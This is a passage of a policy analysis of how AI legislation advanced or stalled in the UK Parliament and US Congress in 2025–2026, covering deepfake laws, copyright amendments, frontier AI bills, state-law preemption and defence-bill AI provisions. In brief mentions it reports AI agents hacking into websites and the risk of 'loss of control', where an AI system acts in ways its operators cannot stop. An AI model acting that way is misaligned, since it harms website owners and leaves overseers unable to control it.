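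The scandal probably had more influence on the steps that followed it. On 12 January the technology secretary announced that creating or requesting such images would become a priority offence under the Online Safety Act, a status that requires platforms to act to stop users encountering them instead of waiting for complaints. Ministers were bringing the 2025 offence into force that month. The technology secretary also began to say that the law on chatbots might need changing. Ministers do not give Grok as the reason in any of their letters about the amendments, but the timing makes a connection likely. The link to the 48-hour rule is weaker, because Owen had been campaigning on intimate images since 2024 and a 2025 American law already had the same time limit.

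The scandal also broke while the crime bill was still open to amendment, so ministers could turn their announcements into clauses within weeks. If users had discovered in May what Grok would do, the bill would already have been law and ministers would have had to look for another.

### The copyright amendments

Kidron tried the same method on the Data Bill in 2025, with the same allies, and lost. She wanted AI developers to tell copyright owners which works they had used to train their models. Ministers were then consulting on copyright and AI, and had said they preferred to let developers use published work unless its owner opted out.

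Peers voted for one version of her amendment by 272 to 125 on 12 May and for another by 287 to 118 a week later. The Commons rejected both, the first on grounds of public spending. By convention, peers do not contest that reason, so Kidron rewrote her proposal to avoid it. Ministers lost two more votes in the Lords in early June. Parallel Parliament records Kidron moving that the Lords "do insist" on its amendment, and Ponsonby's frontbench colleagues replying that they could not prejudge the consultation.

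The next step was double insistence, which could have made the bill fall. Westminster Brief records a minister asking peers whether they wanted "the entire Bill to fall" if the government would not accept Kidron's amendment. It also records a debate on 11 June in which a composer who supported her reminded the House that he and Kidron had both said they did not want to collapse the bill. Peers did not want to lose the bill, and it passed without her disclosure rule.

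Instead, the government's main concession was to publish an assessment of the economic effects and a report on the use of copyright works in AI development. Westminster Brief's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]* quotes a minister offering the report within 12 months of royal assent and adding two subjects from Kidron's original amendment: how to treat models trained overseas and who should enforce the rules. Ministers later cut the deadline to nine months. Copyright owners got no right to find out whether a company had used their work.

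Owen succeeded and Kidron failed with almost the same majorities in the Lords: Owen's was 170 and Kidron's largest was 169. Ministers had already promised the deepfake offence and were arguing about its wording, whereas on copyright they preferred a different policy and AI companies had a lot of money at stake. The Lords could speed up and improve a measure the government already meant to pass, but even four defeats could not make it adopt a copyright policy it didn't want.

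Because the bill had started in the Lords, the Commons could not override peers, who had about as much formal power over it as they ever get. But they could use that power only by letting the bill fall, and by then it contained Owen's offence. Each popular measure that peers add to a bill makes their threat to let it fall less credible.

### An AI clause in a cybersecurity bill

The government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill later became a vehicle for measures on frontier AI, which had no bill of its own. The bill tightens cybersecurity rules for essential services such as energy and water, and for the companies that run their computer systems. Ministers introduced it in November 2025 and carried it over into the session that began in May 2026.

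Backbenchers were the first to see that the bill could carry AI provisions. Alex Sobel tabled a clause for report stage in the Commons that would have given ministers "last-resort" powers over data centres and AI models in an emergency (Sobel, 2026, *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*). MPs completed report stage and third reading on 16 June, and the bill went to the Lords. There, Kidron and Clement-Jones tabled an amendment to add "an AI product or service" to the digital services that the bill covers, according to UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*. It was a probing amendment, which peers use to make a minister explain what a clause means.

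On 12 October ministers said they were considering the subject themselves. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, told MPs that the government was looking at how the bill could better protect against AI cyberattacks and "loss of control", when an AI system acts in ways its operators cannot stop. He mentioned reporting near misses and properly investigating AI incidents.

The government tabled its amendment a week later. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that the amendment is meant to help the government understand how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats, and that consultation and secondary legislation will follow. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, describes much broader powers. By her account, ministers could inspect AI companies, test their systems, require developers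 to run their own tests and penalise those that refused. A foreign developer could come under the rules if, for example, an energy company relied on its model and the developer counted as a critical supplier.

The clause is much narrower than a general AI law, because its powers depend on a link to essential services. They would presumably not cover a model that nobody in those sectors used, however dangerous it was. But the clause would give ministers legal powers over the developers of advanced models without a separate bill, at a time when the prime minister was saying that international agreement should come first.

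The clause was not yet law in early December 2026. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments to the bill on 24 November, and the Lords was due to consider the Commons' changes on 7 December, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026).

### Late clauses get less scrutiny

Smith objects that the AI clause arrived at the last stage suited to substantial amendments, and that a single Monday would be the only real chance to examine it. She opposes the powers and slightly overstates the point, because the bill later went back to both houses. But MPs considering Lords amendments have a few hours for all of them, with no witnesses and no line-by-line scrutiny in committee.

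The rest of the bill moved much more slowly. According to UK Parliament, the Commons committee that examined it in February 2026 received 40 written submissions, from companies such as Microsoft and National Grid and from campaigners including PauseAI UK. None of them could comment on the clause that ministers tabled in October, 341 days after introducing the bill. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI which found that, compared with the United States, developers delayed or withheld 7 percent of model releases in Britain and 11 percent in the EU. A committee could have asked developers whether the new powers would raise the British figure.

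The 48-hour duty had the same weakness, because its text first appeared after committee and report stage were over in both houses. Owen's offence suggests that this is dangerous, since it reached a sensible form only after ministers had withdrawn one draft, peers had changed the next and the Commons had rewritten the result. If the January text had arrived two weeks before the end of the session, parliament might well have passed it unchanged, and prosecutors would now have to prove motive.

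Waiting also does harm. The alternative to a late clause is usually no clause for at least another year, and an image that stays online for that year does damage however well the law is eventually drafted. For a narrow duty with an obvious purpose, a late and slightly rough clause is probably better than waiting. The case for accepting one is weaker when the clause grants powers over an entire industry, because most of the difficulty lies in the detail.

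### Leaving the details to ministers

Ministers can save time by asking parliament for a power and leaving the detail to regulations. They have done this with chatbots, the requirements for reporting an intimate image, and AI incidents in the cybersecurity bill. A clause granting a power is shorter and gives opponents less to attack, and ministers can finish the policy after the bill passes.

Regulations take very little floor time. MPs usually debate the important ones in a small committee for no more than 90 minutes, and many others take effect with no debate. Neither house can normally amend them, so members must accept or reject the whole text, and the Commons has not rejected any since 1979. Regulations suit a technology that changes every few months because a minister can update a definition without waiting for a new bill.

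A ministerial power also ends the backbencher's influence before the important choices are made. Owen could table amendments to a clause, but nobody can table an amendment to regulations. When Kidron or any other peer wins a ministerial power on chatbots, companies have no new duties until a minister writes them, which may never happen. A later minister with different views could also write weak ones.

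The Lords' Delegated Powers and Regulatory Reform Committee examines every bill for powers that go too far, and it reported on the cybersecurity bill in July 2026. In response, Clement-Jones tabled an amendment to remove a power that would have let ministers change part of the Act by regulations, according to UK Parliament. The committee's report could not cover the AI clause, which did not exist until three months later.

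A sponsor who has to accept a power to make regulations instead of a rule can ask for the wording to say that the minister "must" make them, rather than "may", and for a deadline. Owen got both for her review of the reasonable excuse defence. Ministers resist these changes because they would have to finish work they may not have started. That commitment also makes the changes worth asking for before the sponsor gives up the vote.

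## Getting an AI bill through committee and floor in the US Congress

Most bills in Congress never get floor time, even though they don't need a place in a government legislative programme and members can write a bill's rules in full instead of leaving them to later regulations.

### Referral and the chair's decision

The Speaker sends each new House bill to the committee responsible for its subject, on the advice of a nonpartisan official called the parliamentarian. If the bill covers several subjects, the Speaker can send it to more than one committee. The Senate usually sends a bill to only one. Sponsors can sometimes word a bill so that it goes to a friendlier committee chair. For example, a bill that lets victims of deepfakes sue will probably go to a judiciary committee, while one that puts duties on websites will probably go to a commerce committee.

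The chair then decides whether the bill gets a hearing and a markup, the meeting where members amend the text and vote on whether to send it to the full chamber. Chairs can ignore a bill for two years without giving a reason.

Congressional leaders can bypass a committee chair more easily than ordinary members can. House leaders can bring up a bill that no committee has reported. The Senate majority leader can put a bill directly on the calendar, the list of bills ready for the floor. The Senate can also take a bill away from a committee if no senator objects.

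### Fast and slow routes to a vote

The cost in floor time depends heavily on the procedure.

| Procedure | Support needed | Time | What can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspension of the rules (House) | Two thirds of those voting | 40 minutes of debate | The Speaker, or just over a third of those voting |
| Special rule (House) | A majority for the rule, then a majority for the bill | Usually an hour on the rule and at least an hour on the bill | Party leaders or the Rules Committee |
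| Discharge petition (House) | 218 signatures, then a majority | Little debate, but weeks or months of waiting | Too few signatures, or too few days left |
| Unanimous consent (Senate) | No objection | Minutes | One senator |
| Cloture (Senate) | 60 votes to end debate, then a majority | Up to 30 hours after each successful vote to end debate | 41 senators, or a leader who will not spend the time |

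The House usually suspends the rules to pass bills that its leaders expect to be uncontroversial. Under this procedure, members cannot offer amendments from the floor. The Speaker decides whom to call on to make the motion, so even a bill with the support of 400 members needs the Speaker's cooperation to pass this way.

A discharge petition lets House members force a vote that their leaders oppose. The bill must first have spent 30 legislative days in committee, which can take months because only days when the House sits count. After 218 members have signed, another seven legislative days must pass before one of them can give notice of the motion. The House then has two legislative days to take it up. Signatures are public, and members of the majority party seldom want to embarrass their own leaders. In November 2025, however, a petition on releasing the government's files on Jeffrey Epstein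 reached 218 signatures. The Speaker, Mike Johnson, then scheduled the bill himself, and it passed by 427 votes to 1.

In the Senate, party staff usually ask every office beforehand whether it would object to a unanimous consent request. If any senator objects, the majority leader can try cloture, the procedure for ending debate. Sixteen senators sign a motion, the Senate votes on it two days later, and if it passes, up to 30 more hours of debate can follow. The leader may need to do this once to take up the bill and again to finish it. One determined opponent can therefore make the Senate spend up to 60 hours on a bill that 99 senators support, almost as much time as the House of Commons gives to all private members' bills in a session. Opponents often give up sooner, but leaders have to plan in case they don't.

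### The odds of becoming law

Members introduced about 15,000 bills in the 2021–22 Congress, and 362 measures (roughly 2.4 percent) became law. In 2023–24 they introduced about 16,000, and 274 (1.7 percent) became law. These rates are lower than the 4.4 percent for British private members' bills, but they understate a sponsor's chances because Congress often passes the text of one bill inside another.

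AI bills are harder to count. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler et al., 2025) reports that members proposed 88 AI-related bills in 2022 and 181 in 2023. No settled total exists for 2025–26. A search for "artificial intelligence" would pick up a defence bill that mentions the phrase once and could miss a bill on automated hiring that never uses it.

The partial figures show bills stalling between committee and the floor. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on 17 September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, on intimate images, is the clearest case in this Congress of a standalone bill on an AI harm becoming law. If members had introduced AI bills at the 2023 rate for two years, the Act would be one success among 362 bills, or about 0.3 percent. The real number of bills was probably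 higher and the success rate lower.

Sharma, Krishnagiri and colleagues (2026) wrote in *V.O.I.C.E (Voice, Ownership, Identity, Control, Expression)* that Congress had passed no AI regulatory bill. That is true only if the TAKE IT DOWN Act counts as a law about intimate images instead of a law about AI. The act covers both real and AI-made images, which helped it pass because members could vote for it without agreeing on a general approach to AI.

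### How the TAKE IT DOWN Act passed

The TAKE IT DOWN Act makes it a crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of someone without their consent, and it requires platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The Senate first passed it by unanimous consent in early December 2024, with a month of that Congress left, but House leaders did not bring it to the floor (Deseret News, 2025). Negotiators put the text into a year-end spending package, which Elon Musk helped defeat at the last minute (Axios, 2025). The bill died when the Congress ended in January.

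Ted Cruz, the bill's lead sponsor, reintroduced it that same month. He had just become chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, so he controlled one of the stages where it could have stalled. The Senate passed it unanimously again on 13 February 2025, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

The House took it up 74 days later. The Congressional Record's *Tools to Address Known Exploitation by Immobilizing Technological Deepfakes* (2025) shows Gus Bilirakis, a Florida Republican, moving to suspend the rules and pass S. 146, the Senate's bill. Because the House passed the Senate's text unchanged, the chambers had nothing to negotiate and the Senate did not have to vote again. The official log, copied by FastDemocracy, records forty minutes of debate and a 409 to 2 vote, which was postponed until later the same day. President Trump signed the bill on 19 May.

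The Act probably took less than an hour of floor time across the two chambers in 2025, not counting time spent voting. Two members voted against it in the House, where it needed only 274 of the 411 votes cast. In the Senate, a single objection would have blocked the unanimous consent request.

Suspension is fast, but it does not allow amendments. The Washington Post quoted Lia Holland of Fight for the Future, a digital rights group, who called the bill "well-intentioned but poorly drafted" and expected people to abuse the removal rule to get legitimate material they disliked taken down. A House member who agreed could not have offered an amendment to fix this and could only have voted against the whole bill, which also made it a crime to post fake nudes of teenagers.

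The bill was not much less controversial in April 2025 than in December 2024. The same Speaker was in charge, and the Senate had passed it without objection both times. The president's involvement had changed, with Trump pushing for the bill and his wife Melania campaigning for it. Cruz thanked her and the House leadership in a statement published by the Office of Senator Amy Klobuchar, his Democratic co-sponsor. The shortage of days in December 2024 must also have mattered, but the House could have found forty minutes for the bill if it had wanted to pass it.

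### Why the DEFIANCE Act is still waiting

The DEFIANCE Act would address the same harm by letting people shown in sexual deepfakes sue anyone who knowingly made or shared them without consent. Semblen's *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)* puts damages at $150,000, or $250,000 if the deepfake is connected with sexual assault, stalking or harassment. Victims would have ten years to sue after discovering the image or turning 18, whichever came later.

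The Senate has passed the DEFIANCE Act twice by unanimous consent. The first time was in July 2024, and the bill then died in the House. Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, reintroduced it in May 2025, and it went to the Judiciary Committee. According to the action log on wtfvote.us' *DEFIANCE Act of 2025*, senators discharged the committee and passed the bill on the same day, 13 January 2026, the month of the scandal over Grok's sexualised pictures. The process took minutes, after a wait of 237 days.

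The bill then stopped at the House. Semblen lists it as "held at the desk", which means the House has received it but has not sent it to a committee. Leaders could call it up under suspension on any suitable day. CBS News' *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote* (2026) reported that Hilton went to the Capitol on 17 November to ask for a vote. At the last report, the House had still not voted. By 5 December, the bill had been there for 326 days.

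Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, and Laurel Lee, a Florida Republican, are the lead sponsors of the House version. Raw Story's *Terrified GOP scuttles 'splashy' bill to stop foe* (2026) summarises a Politico report in which four people working on the bill said Republican leaders were blocking it to deny Ocasio-Cortez a victory before a possible presidential campaign. Jim Jordan, who chairs the House Judiciary Committee, called the bill a "very important piece of legislation" but acknowledged that the committee had no plans to act on it.

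The four anonymous sources want the bill to pass, so they are not neutral, and leaders may privately worry about encouraging more lawsuits. But Jordan did not object to anything in the bill. Lee, who had no reason to embarrass her own party, said on the record that she had "growing concern" and that this should not be a barrier to a vote.

A discharge petition would be difficult. The Senate's bill is not in a committee, so a petition would have to start from the House version. Even if all of the nearly 60 cosponsors that version had in July signed, the petition would need about 160 more signatures. It would also need more sitting days than the House is likely to have before the Congress ends in early January 2027. Fight for the Future's *Pass the DEFIANCE Act!* therefore asks supporters to pressure Johnson directly. The group had criticised the drafting of TAKE IT DOWN but praises this bill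 for being specific.

### Where the other AI bills stand

The other harms have reached different stages.

| Harm | Bill | Last recorded step | Next obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots used by children | Senate child-safety proposals | Cleared committee, 5 August 2026 | Senate floor, then agreement with the House |
| Use of a person's likeness | NO FAKES Act | Cleared committee, 18 June 2026 | Senate floor |
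| Automated decisions | Stop Spying Bosses Act | Introduced | Committee |
| Frontier AI | Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act | One senator objected, 16 September 2026 | Senate floor |
| Frontier AI | Warner's risk management bill | One senator objected, 29 September 2026 | Senate floor |
| Frontier AI | Hawley and Blumenthal's evaluation bill | Sponsors asked leaders for a vote, September 2026 | Getting Senate leaders to schedule it |
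| Frontier AI | FRONTIER Act | Introduced 23 July 2026; probably cleared committee | House floor |

Bills to protect children who use chatbots have support in both chambers, but the chambers have not agreed on a text. In June, Senators John Curtis, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, proposed federal rules for chatbot companies on child safety, privacy and parental control (Ripon Advance, *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis*, 2026). On 29 June the House overwhelmingly passed its own package on children's online safety (PYMNTS, *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects*, 2026). On 5 August a Senate committee advanced four proposals on children's safety, including measures on chatbots. Several senators had called the House package "toothless" (Law360, *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation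 Clears Panel*).

One of the four was the Kids Online Safety Act, which the committee approved unanimously (Hagen, 2026, *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*). Nearly everyone in Congress wants to protect children online, but the House and Senate still have not agreed on how strict the duties should be, and neither suspension nor unanimous consent can resolve that disagreement.

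The NO FAKES Act would create the first federal right over AI-made copies of a person's voice or likeness. Platforms could owe up to $750,000 for each work, according to Tech Times' *NO FAKES Act Heads to Senate Vote June 18* (2026). The bill that cleared the committee on June 18 would require platforms to remove copies that the person had not licensed, according to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026). With that much money at stake, platforms have good reason to look for one senator willing to object.

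Bills on automated decisions have made the least visible progress. The Stop Spying Bosses Act would require employers to tell workers about surveillance and how it affects decisions about them. Sharma and colleagues list it as a proposal, alongside a bill to require disclosure when political advertisements use AI. The employer disclosure requirement would affect companies in every industry, and it lacks the obvious wrongdoer that a bill on fake nudes targets.

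### Frontier AI and the single objection

Frontier AI drew unusual attention in September 2026, after current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI publicly warned that their companies' products could threaten human survival. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) described several new bipartisan efforts within about a week. Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal asked leaders for a vote on their bill to set up a federal programme for assessing AI systems, citing recent cases of AI agents hacking into websites.

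John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, tried the fastest route for his bill, which would require AI companies to have a "kill switch" that they, not the government, would control. According to *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026), he did not know whether anyone would object but thought this was the only idea with a chance in the near term. He said an AI bill "would be impossible" before the midterm elections and probably afterwards too.

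On 16 September, Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected to passing John Kennedy's AI "kill switch" bill by unanimous consent (Touchberry, 2026, *John Kennedy's AI ‘kill switch’ bill killed by Rand Paul*). Paul argued that Congress needed to understand AI regulation better first, as Bolt (2026) reported approvingly in *Rand Paul Blocks John Kennedy's AI ‘Kill Switch’ Bill*. His point is fair as far as procedure goes, because unanimous consent would have passed the bill without debate.

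Thirteen days later, Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked the Senate to pass his AI risk management bill by unanimous consent, and Cruz objected. Cruz had himself used unanimous consent to pass TAKE IT DOWN. Two of Warner's other bills passed the Senate, one on cybersecurity in health care and one on customer service at the tax agency (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

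Neither objection formally killed a bill, because the majority leader could still have sought cloture. But when Paul objected, the Senate had about two weeks left before its election recess, and when Cruz objected, it had only days. Late in a session, an objection works almost like a veto because the leader no longer has time to overcome it.

The House faced the same recess. Its main frontier bill was the FRONTIER Act, a standalone bill drawn from the broader Great American AI Act, according to *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026) reports that the bill would require risk assessments, independent audits and incident reports from the largest developers, and set national standards to avoid a patchwork of state laws. The bill was probably among the eleven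 that had cleared committee, since it matches Saxena's description of one measure.

The FRONTIER Act separates the frontier rules from a larger bill, following the same logic as McClure's narrow bill in New Zealand, but it had not received a floor vote by mid-September. Solender reports that Johnson had signalled the House would not act on AI before the recess and had warned against smothering innovation with burdensome rules. Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax.

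More proposals followed in October. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes a draft bill to make it easier to sue AI developers and a separate framework for catastrophic risks. Both came from Democrats, who could not schedule them because they were the minority party in both chambers.

### Objections or leaders' preferences?

Congress's fast procedures can be expected to favour bills on harms that no member objects to addressing. The Senate record is consistent with this. Both bills on sexual deepfakes passed by unanimous consent, twice each, while Kennedy's and Warner's frontier bills were each stopped by one objection. The objectors and one of the sponsors were Republicans. *Congress faces AI test as debate explodes over industry regulation* (Touchberry, 2026) likewise found lawmakers "all over the map" on AI, even within their own parties. A leader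 has little reason to spend days on a bill that divides the majority.

It explains much less about the House. The two deepfake bills addressed the same harm, both had passed the Senate without objection, and the House could have taken up either under the same forty-minute procedure. The House voted on TAKE IT DOWN in 74 days but had still not voted on DEFIANCE after more than 300. Opposition cannot easily explain the difference, since digital rights campaigners criticised TAKE IT DOWN rather than DEFIANCE.

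The rival view is that party leaders' preferences matter more, and these two bills are the best evidence for it. Leaders moved TAKE IT DOWN after the president and first lady backed it. If Politico's account is right, they held back DEFIANCE because of who would get the credit. They may therefore have blocked a policy that many of their members liked, which goes beyond the earlier chatbot example of Cox and McCubbins's theory, in which leaders block a policy that most of their party dislikes.

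Floor time was not the real constraint in the House. At forty minutes of debate each, the eleven AI bills would have taken seven hours and twenty minutes. Some could not have won two thirds of the vote, but leaders did not try to pass any of them in that period. The House did find time on 16 September to pass a bill on the electricity costs of data centres. News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) called a measure on those costs "relatively toothless" and the only AI action Congress could plausibly take before the elections.

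The frontier AI case cannot settle the argument, because individual senators objected and the leaders were also unenthusiastic. Popularity with voters does not seem to have been enough to get a bill through Congress. In a Quinnipiac poll reported in Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026), 91 percent of Americans wanted the country to set safety guardrails for AI.

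The lack of an objection therefore looks nearly essential for a quick Senate vote, but it does not get a bill onto the House floor. In the Senate, an objection turns a vote that takes minutes into one that may take days, and the majority leader then decides whether the bill is worth the time. In the House, the Speaker can withhold even a vote that would take little time. Two deepfake bills are a small sample, and they differ in content as well as in their sponsors. A better test would be for Lee to reintroduce DEFIANCE in the next Congress with the same text and without Ocasio-Cortez as co-lead. If the same leaders then passed it quickly, its content could not have been what held it up before.

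Someone planning a bill can act on this before the test is done. The sponsor needs to find likely objectors in the Senate while there is still time to change the text or for the leader to use cloture. In the House, a lead sponsor from the majority party may be worth more than another fifty cosponsors. Getting the Senate's text to the House early in the two-year Congress also helps, so that the House can pass it unchanged, as it did with the TAKE IT DOWN Act.

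## Attaching AI provisions to must-pass bills in Congress

A sponsor who cannot get a separate vote on an AI bill can try to attach it to one of the few must-pass bills each year, but the members who write those bills decide what else to include.

### Why a few bills pass every year

Spending bills have the firmest deadline. Most federal agencies' money runs out on 30 September, and without new funding or a temporary extension they must stop much of their work.

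The annual National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) has a softer deadline. It sets military policy while separate bills supply most of the money, so the armed forces would keep running if it failed. But some legal powers would lapse. The House Armed Services Committee's *FY26 NDAA Conference Text Legislative Summary*, for example, lists a one-year extension of expiring bonuses and special pay. Congress has passed a defence authorisation every year for more than six decades, and neither party wants to break that record and let soldiers' bonuses lapse.

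Each chamber's armed services committee writes its own version of the defence bill. The senior members of both committees then settle the differences, now usually in private talks instead of a formal conference committee. The two chambers normally vote on the result without amending it. Party leaders join the talks when someone wants to add a subject outside defence.

A majority party can also use budget reconciliation, a procedure for tax and spending bills that limits Senate debate to 20 hours and needs only a simple majority. These bills have no annual deadline, but a party that has put its main programme into one is under strong pressure to pass it.

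### What keeps a measure out

The House requires amendments to be germane, meaning on the same subject as the bill, but the Rules Committee can waive this requirement. The Senate has no general germaneness rule, although it applies one after cloture and to budget bills. A formal conference committee must keep to the matters on which the chambers disagree. Negotiators who meet privately instead are not bound by that limit, because their agreement reaches the floor as new text.

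Relevance rules therefore keep very little out of the defence bill. The Washington Examiner's *AI regulation ban eludes White House despite defense bill push* reports that members were negotiating in late 2025 over whether to add sanctions relief and housing policy. The need for agreement among committee leaders is a stricter limit. Mike Rogers, the Alabama Republican who chairs the House Armed Services Committee, said that additions have historically needed the consent of the "four corners" of the committees responsible for the subject, meaning the chair and the senior minority member in each chamber. A proposal under both the judiciary and the commerce committees would need eight people to agree, half of them from the minority party.

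A reconciliation bill can pass the Senate without minority votes, but the Byrd rule bars provisions that do not belong in a budget. A provision breaks the rule if it has no effect on federal spending or revenue, or if that effect is "merely incidental" to another purpose. Any senator can object, the presiding officer decides with the parliamentarian's advice, and waiving the rule takes 60 votes. A plain ban on nudification tools would almost certainly break the rule, but a grant for states that ban them might not, so sponsors have an incentive to write regulation as a condition on federal funding.

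### The attempt to block state AI laws

The biggest fight over an AI provision in a must-pass bill was about preemption, the use of federal law to override state law. House Republicans put a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws into their reconciliation bill, which passed the House in May 2025 by 215 votes to 214. In the Senate, Ted Cruz rewrote the ban as a funding condition that required states to stop enforcing such laws if they wanted a share of a new $500 million fund for AI and broadband infrastructure. The Senate parliamentarian accepted a version of this condition.

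The Byrd rule changed the ban's form, but other senators stopped it. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican whose state protects musicians against AI imitations of their voices, negotiated a five-year version with exceptions and then abandoned it. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 for her amendment to remove the provision. The margin exaggerates the opposition, since Cruz voted for removal once he was clearly going to lose.

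Supporters of preemption turned to the defence bill, the NDAA, that November. StateScoop reported that Trump told Congress to "Put it in the NDAA, or pass a separate Bill", and Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, tried to add it. Neither chamber's version contained preemption, and MacKenzie, writing for an advocacy group, complained in *Last-Minute AI Law Preemption May Sneak into the NDAA* that nobody had published a text. *Fight over state-level AI rules heats up in Congress* (Everett, 2025) reported that the White House and its allies were still pushing for preemption at the start of December.

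Rogers opposed adding AI preemption to the defence bill because the four corners had not agreed. Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, objected to the policy itself, which he considered a giveaway to large technology companies. On 2 December Scalise conceded that the bill "wasn't the best place" for preemption. Insurance Journal (2025) treated his remark as preemption's second defeat of the year. PYMNTS quotes Scalise as saying that preemption needed "a separate coalition". The final text left it out, according to MeriTalk.

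Preemption of state AI laws had the support of the president, House leaders and some of the richest companies in the world, yet attempts to attach it to must-pass bills failed twice in six months. Attaching a provision to a must-pass bill gets it floor time, but it still needs votes. A divisive provision also puts the rest of the bill at risk, which gives those responsible for the bill a good reason to refuse it.

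### The same dispute in 2026

In June 2026 supporters of preempting state AI laws began offering federal rules in return. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft that would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. It would also stop states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. The draft would also extend through fiscal 2035 an expiring 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that one safety group thought the draft did too little about advanced AI.

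Days later the White House proposed a larger exchange. According to Stan (2026), in *White House offers to trade state AI preemption for federal online safety*, officials were negotiating to block state AI laws in return for the Kids Online Safety Act, the NO FAKES Act and federal age verification. Free speech groups objected. The offer addressed Blackburn's 2025 argument that Congress should pass protections like these before it stopped states from acting.

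The House passed its version of the next defence bill in July by 216 votes to 212, largely on party lines (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). In mid-October, Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, were still comparing it with a Senate committee's text rather than one passed by the full Senate. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, warned in July that preemption could return in this bill because an election year leaves few other bills that could carry it.

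According to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026), senators had also secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the defence legislation earlier in the year. Such an exemption could let rival developers agree on safety measures that competition law might otherwise treat as collusion. This had become a practical question by September, when OpenAI joined Anthropic in pledging to slow development.

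Democrats won at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats in the November elections, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), and they take control in January 2027. Republicans who wanted preemption therefore had only weeks left in charge, while Democrats could wait for a text they liked better. Some senators still hoped to attach online safety legislation to the defence bill, according to *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* (Mollenkamp, 2026). The exchange that the White House had suggested in June therefore remained possible, though Democrats had reason to ask for more.

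The final compromise is the best place to check the outcome, because in 2025 neither chamber's earlier bill indicated what leaders would try to add in the last weeks.

### What defence acts have enacted

Each defence act is named for the fiscal year it covers, so the one Congress passed in December 2025 is the 2026 act. Basumallik and colleagues count nearly two dozen AI provisions in it. The table lists the main ones, along with earlier measures.

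| Act | Subject | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | National AI policy | A White House office to coordinate AI research, and voluntary guidance on AI risks |
| 2024 | Autonomous weapons | A briefing to Congress within 30 days of any change to the Pentagon's policy |
| 2025 | Autonomous weapons | Yearly reports until the end of 2029 on approvals and deployments |
| 2026 | Autonomous weapons | Written notice within 30 days when the Pentagon waives its policy |
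| 2026 | Advanced AI | A steering committee, with a report due by 31 January 2027 |
| 2026 | Assessment of AI models | A standard method by June 2027, and assessments of major systems by January 2028 |
| 2026 | Security of AI systems | Physical and cybersecurity standards that also apply to contractors |
| 2026 | Training and testing | A task force on isolated environments where staff can try out AI |
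| 2026 | Foreign AI | A ban on certain products, such as DeepSeek's |

None of the provisions in the table gives a remedy to people whose faces appear in sexual deepfakes or whose job applications were rejected by a computer. The four-corners test explains much of this. Members of the armed services committees can put a duty on the Pentagon into their own bill without asking another committee, but the sponsor of a chatbot provision first needs the agreement of committees in both chambers. The 2021 measure shows that a civilian subject can be included when those committees agree, but it assigned tasks to the government and did not change companies' duties.

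An annual bill also lets Congress build on earlier work. Congress first asked for notice of changes to the autonomous weapons policy, then for yearly reports, and then for notice of each waiver. For this year's bill, an amendment in the House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 CITI EN BLOC 1* would have the Pentagon explain how it plans to set up an AI institute under the 2026 act. The sponsor of a consumer law that passes once has no comparable yearly chance to correct it.

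The measures are weaker than the list may suggest because most require only plans and reports. The steering committee has no staff or budget of its own and has to meet only once every three months. As of 30 June 2026, no public information showed whether the Pentagon had set it up by the April deadline. Mandatory assessments cover systems with at least 500 users a year and exclude those still in research, so Basumallik and colleagues worry that the assessments could miss some of the most powerful systems.

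This year's NDAA drafts are more demanding. The House version would give the Pentagon a year to update its autonomous weapons policy, and the Senate committee's version would write much of that policy into law. Strained relations between Congress and the Pentagon may be part of the reason, since members who distrust a department usually give it more detailed instructions. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) describes a year of public disagreement between the two over the Iran war and the firing of military leaders.

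### What the president did without Congress

The defence bill is the easiest vehicle for AI measures, but defence is also the area where the president least needs a new statute, because he can direct the armed forces without one. In a memorandum of 5 June 2026, Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the same weapons policy, a quarter of the time in the House bill. A later president could withdraw that instruction just as quickly, but could not repeal a statute without Congress.

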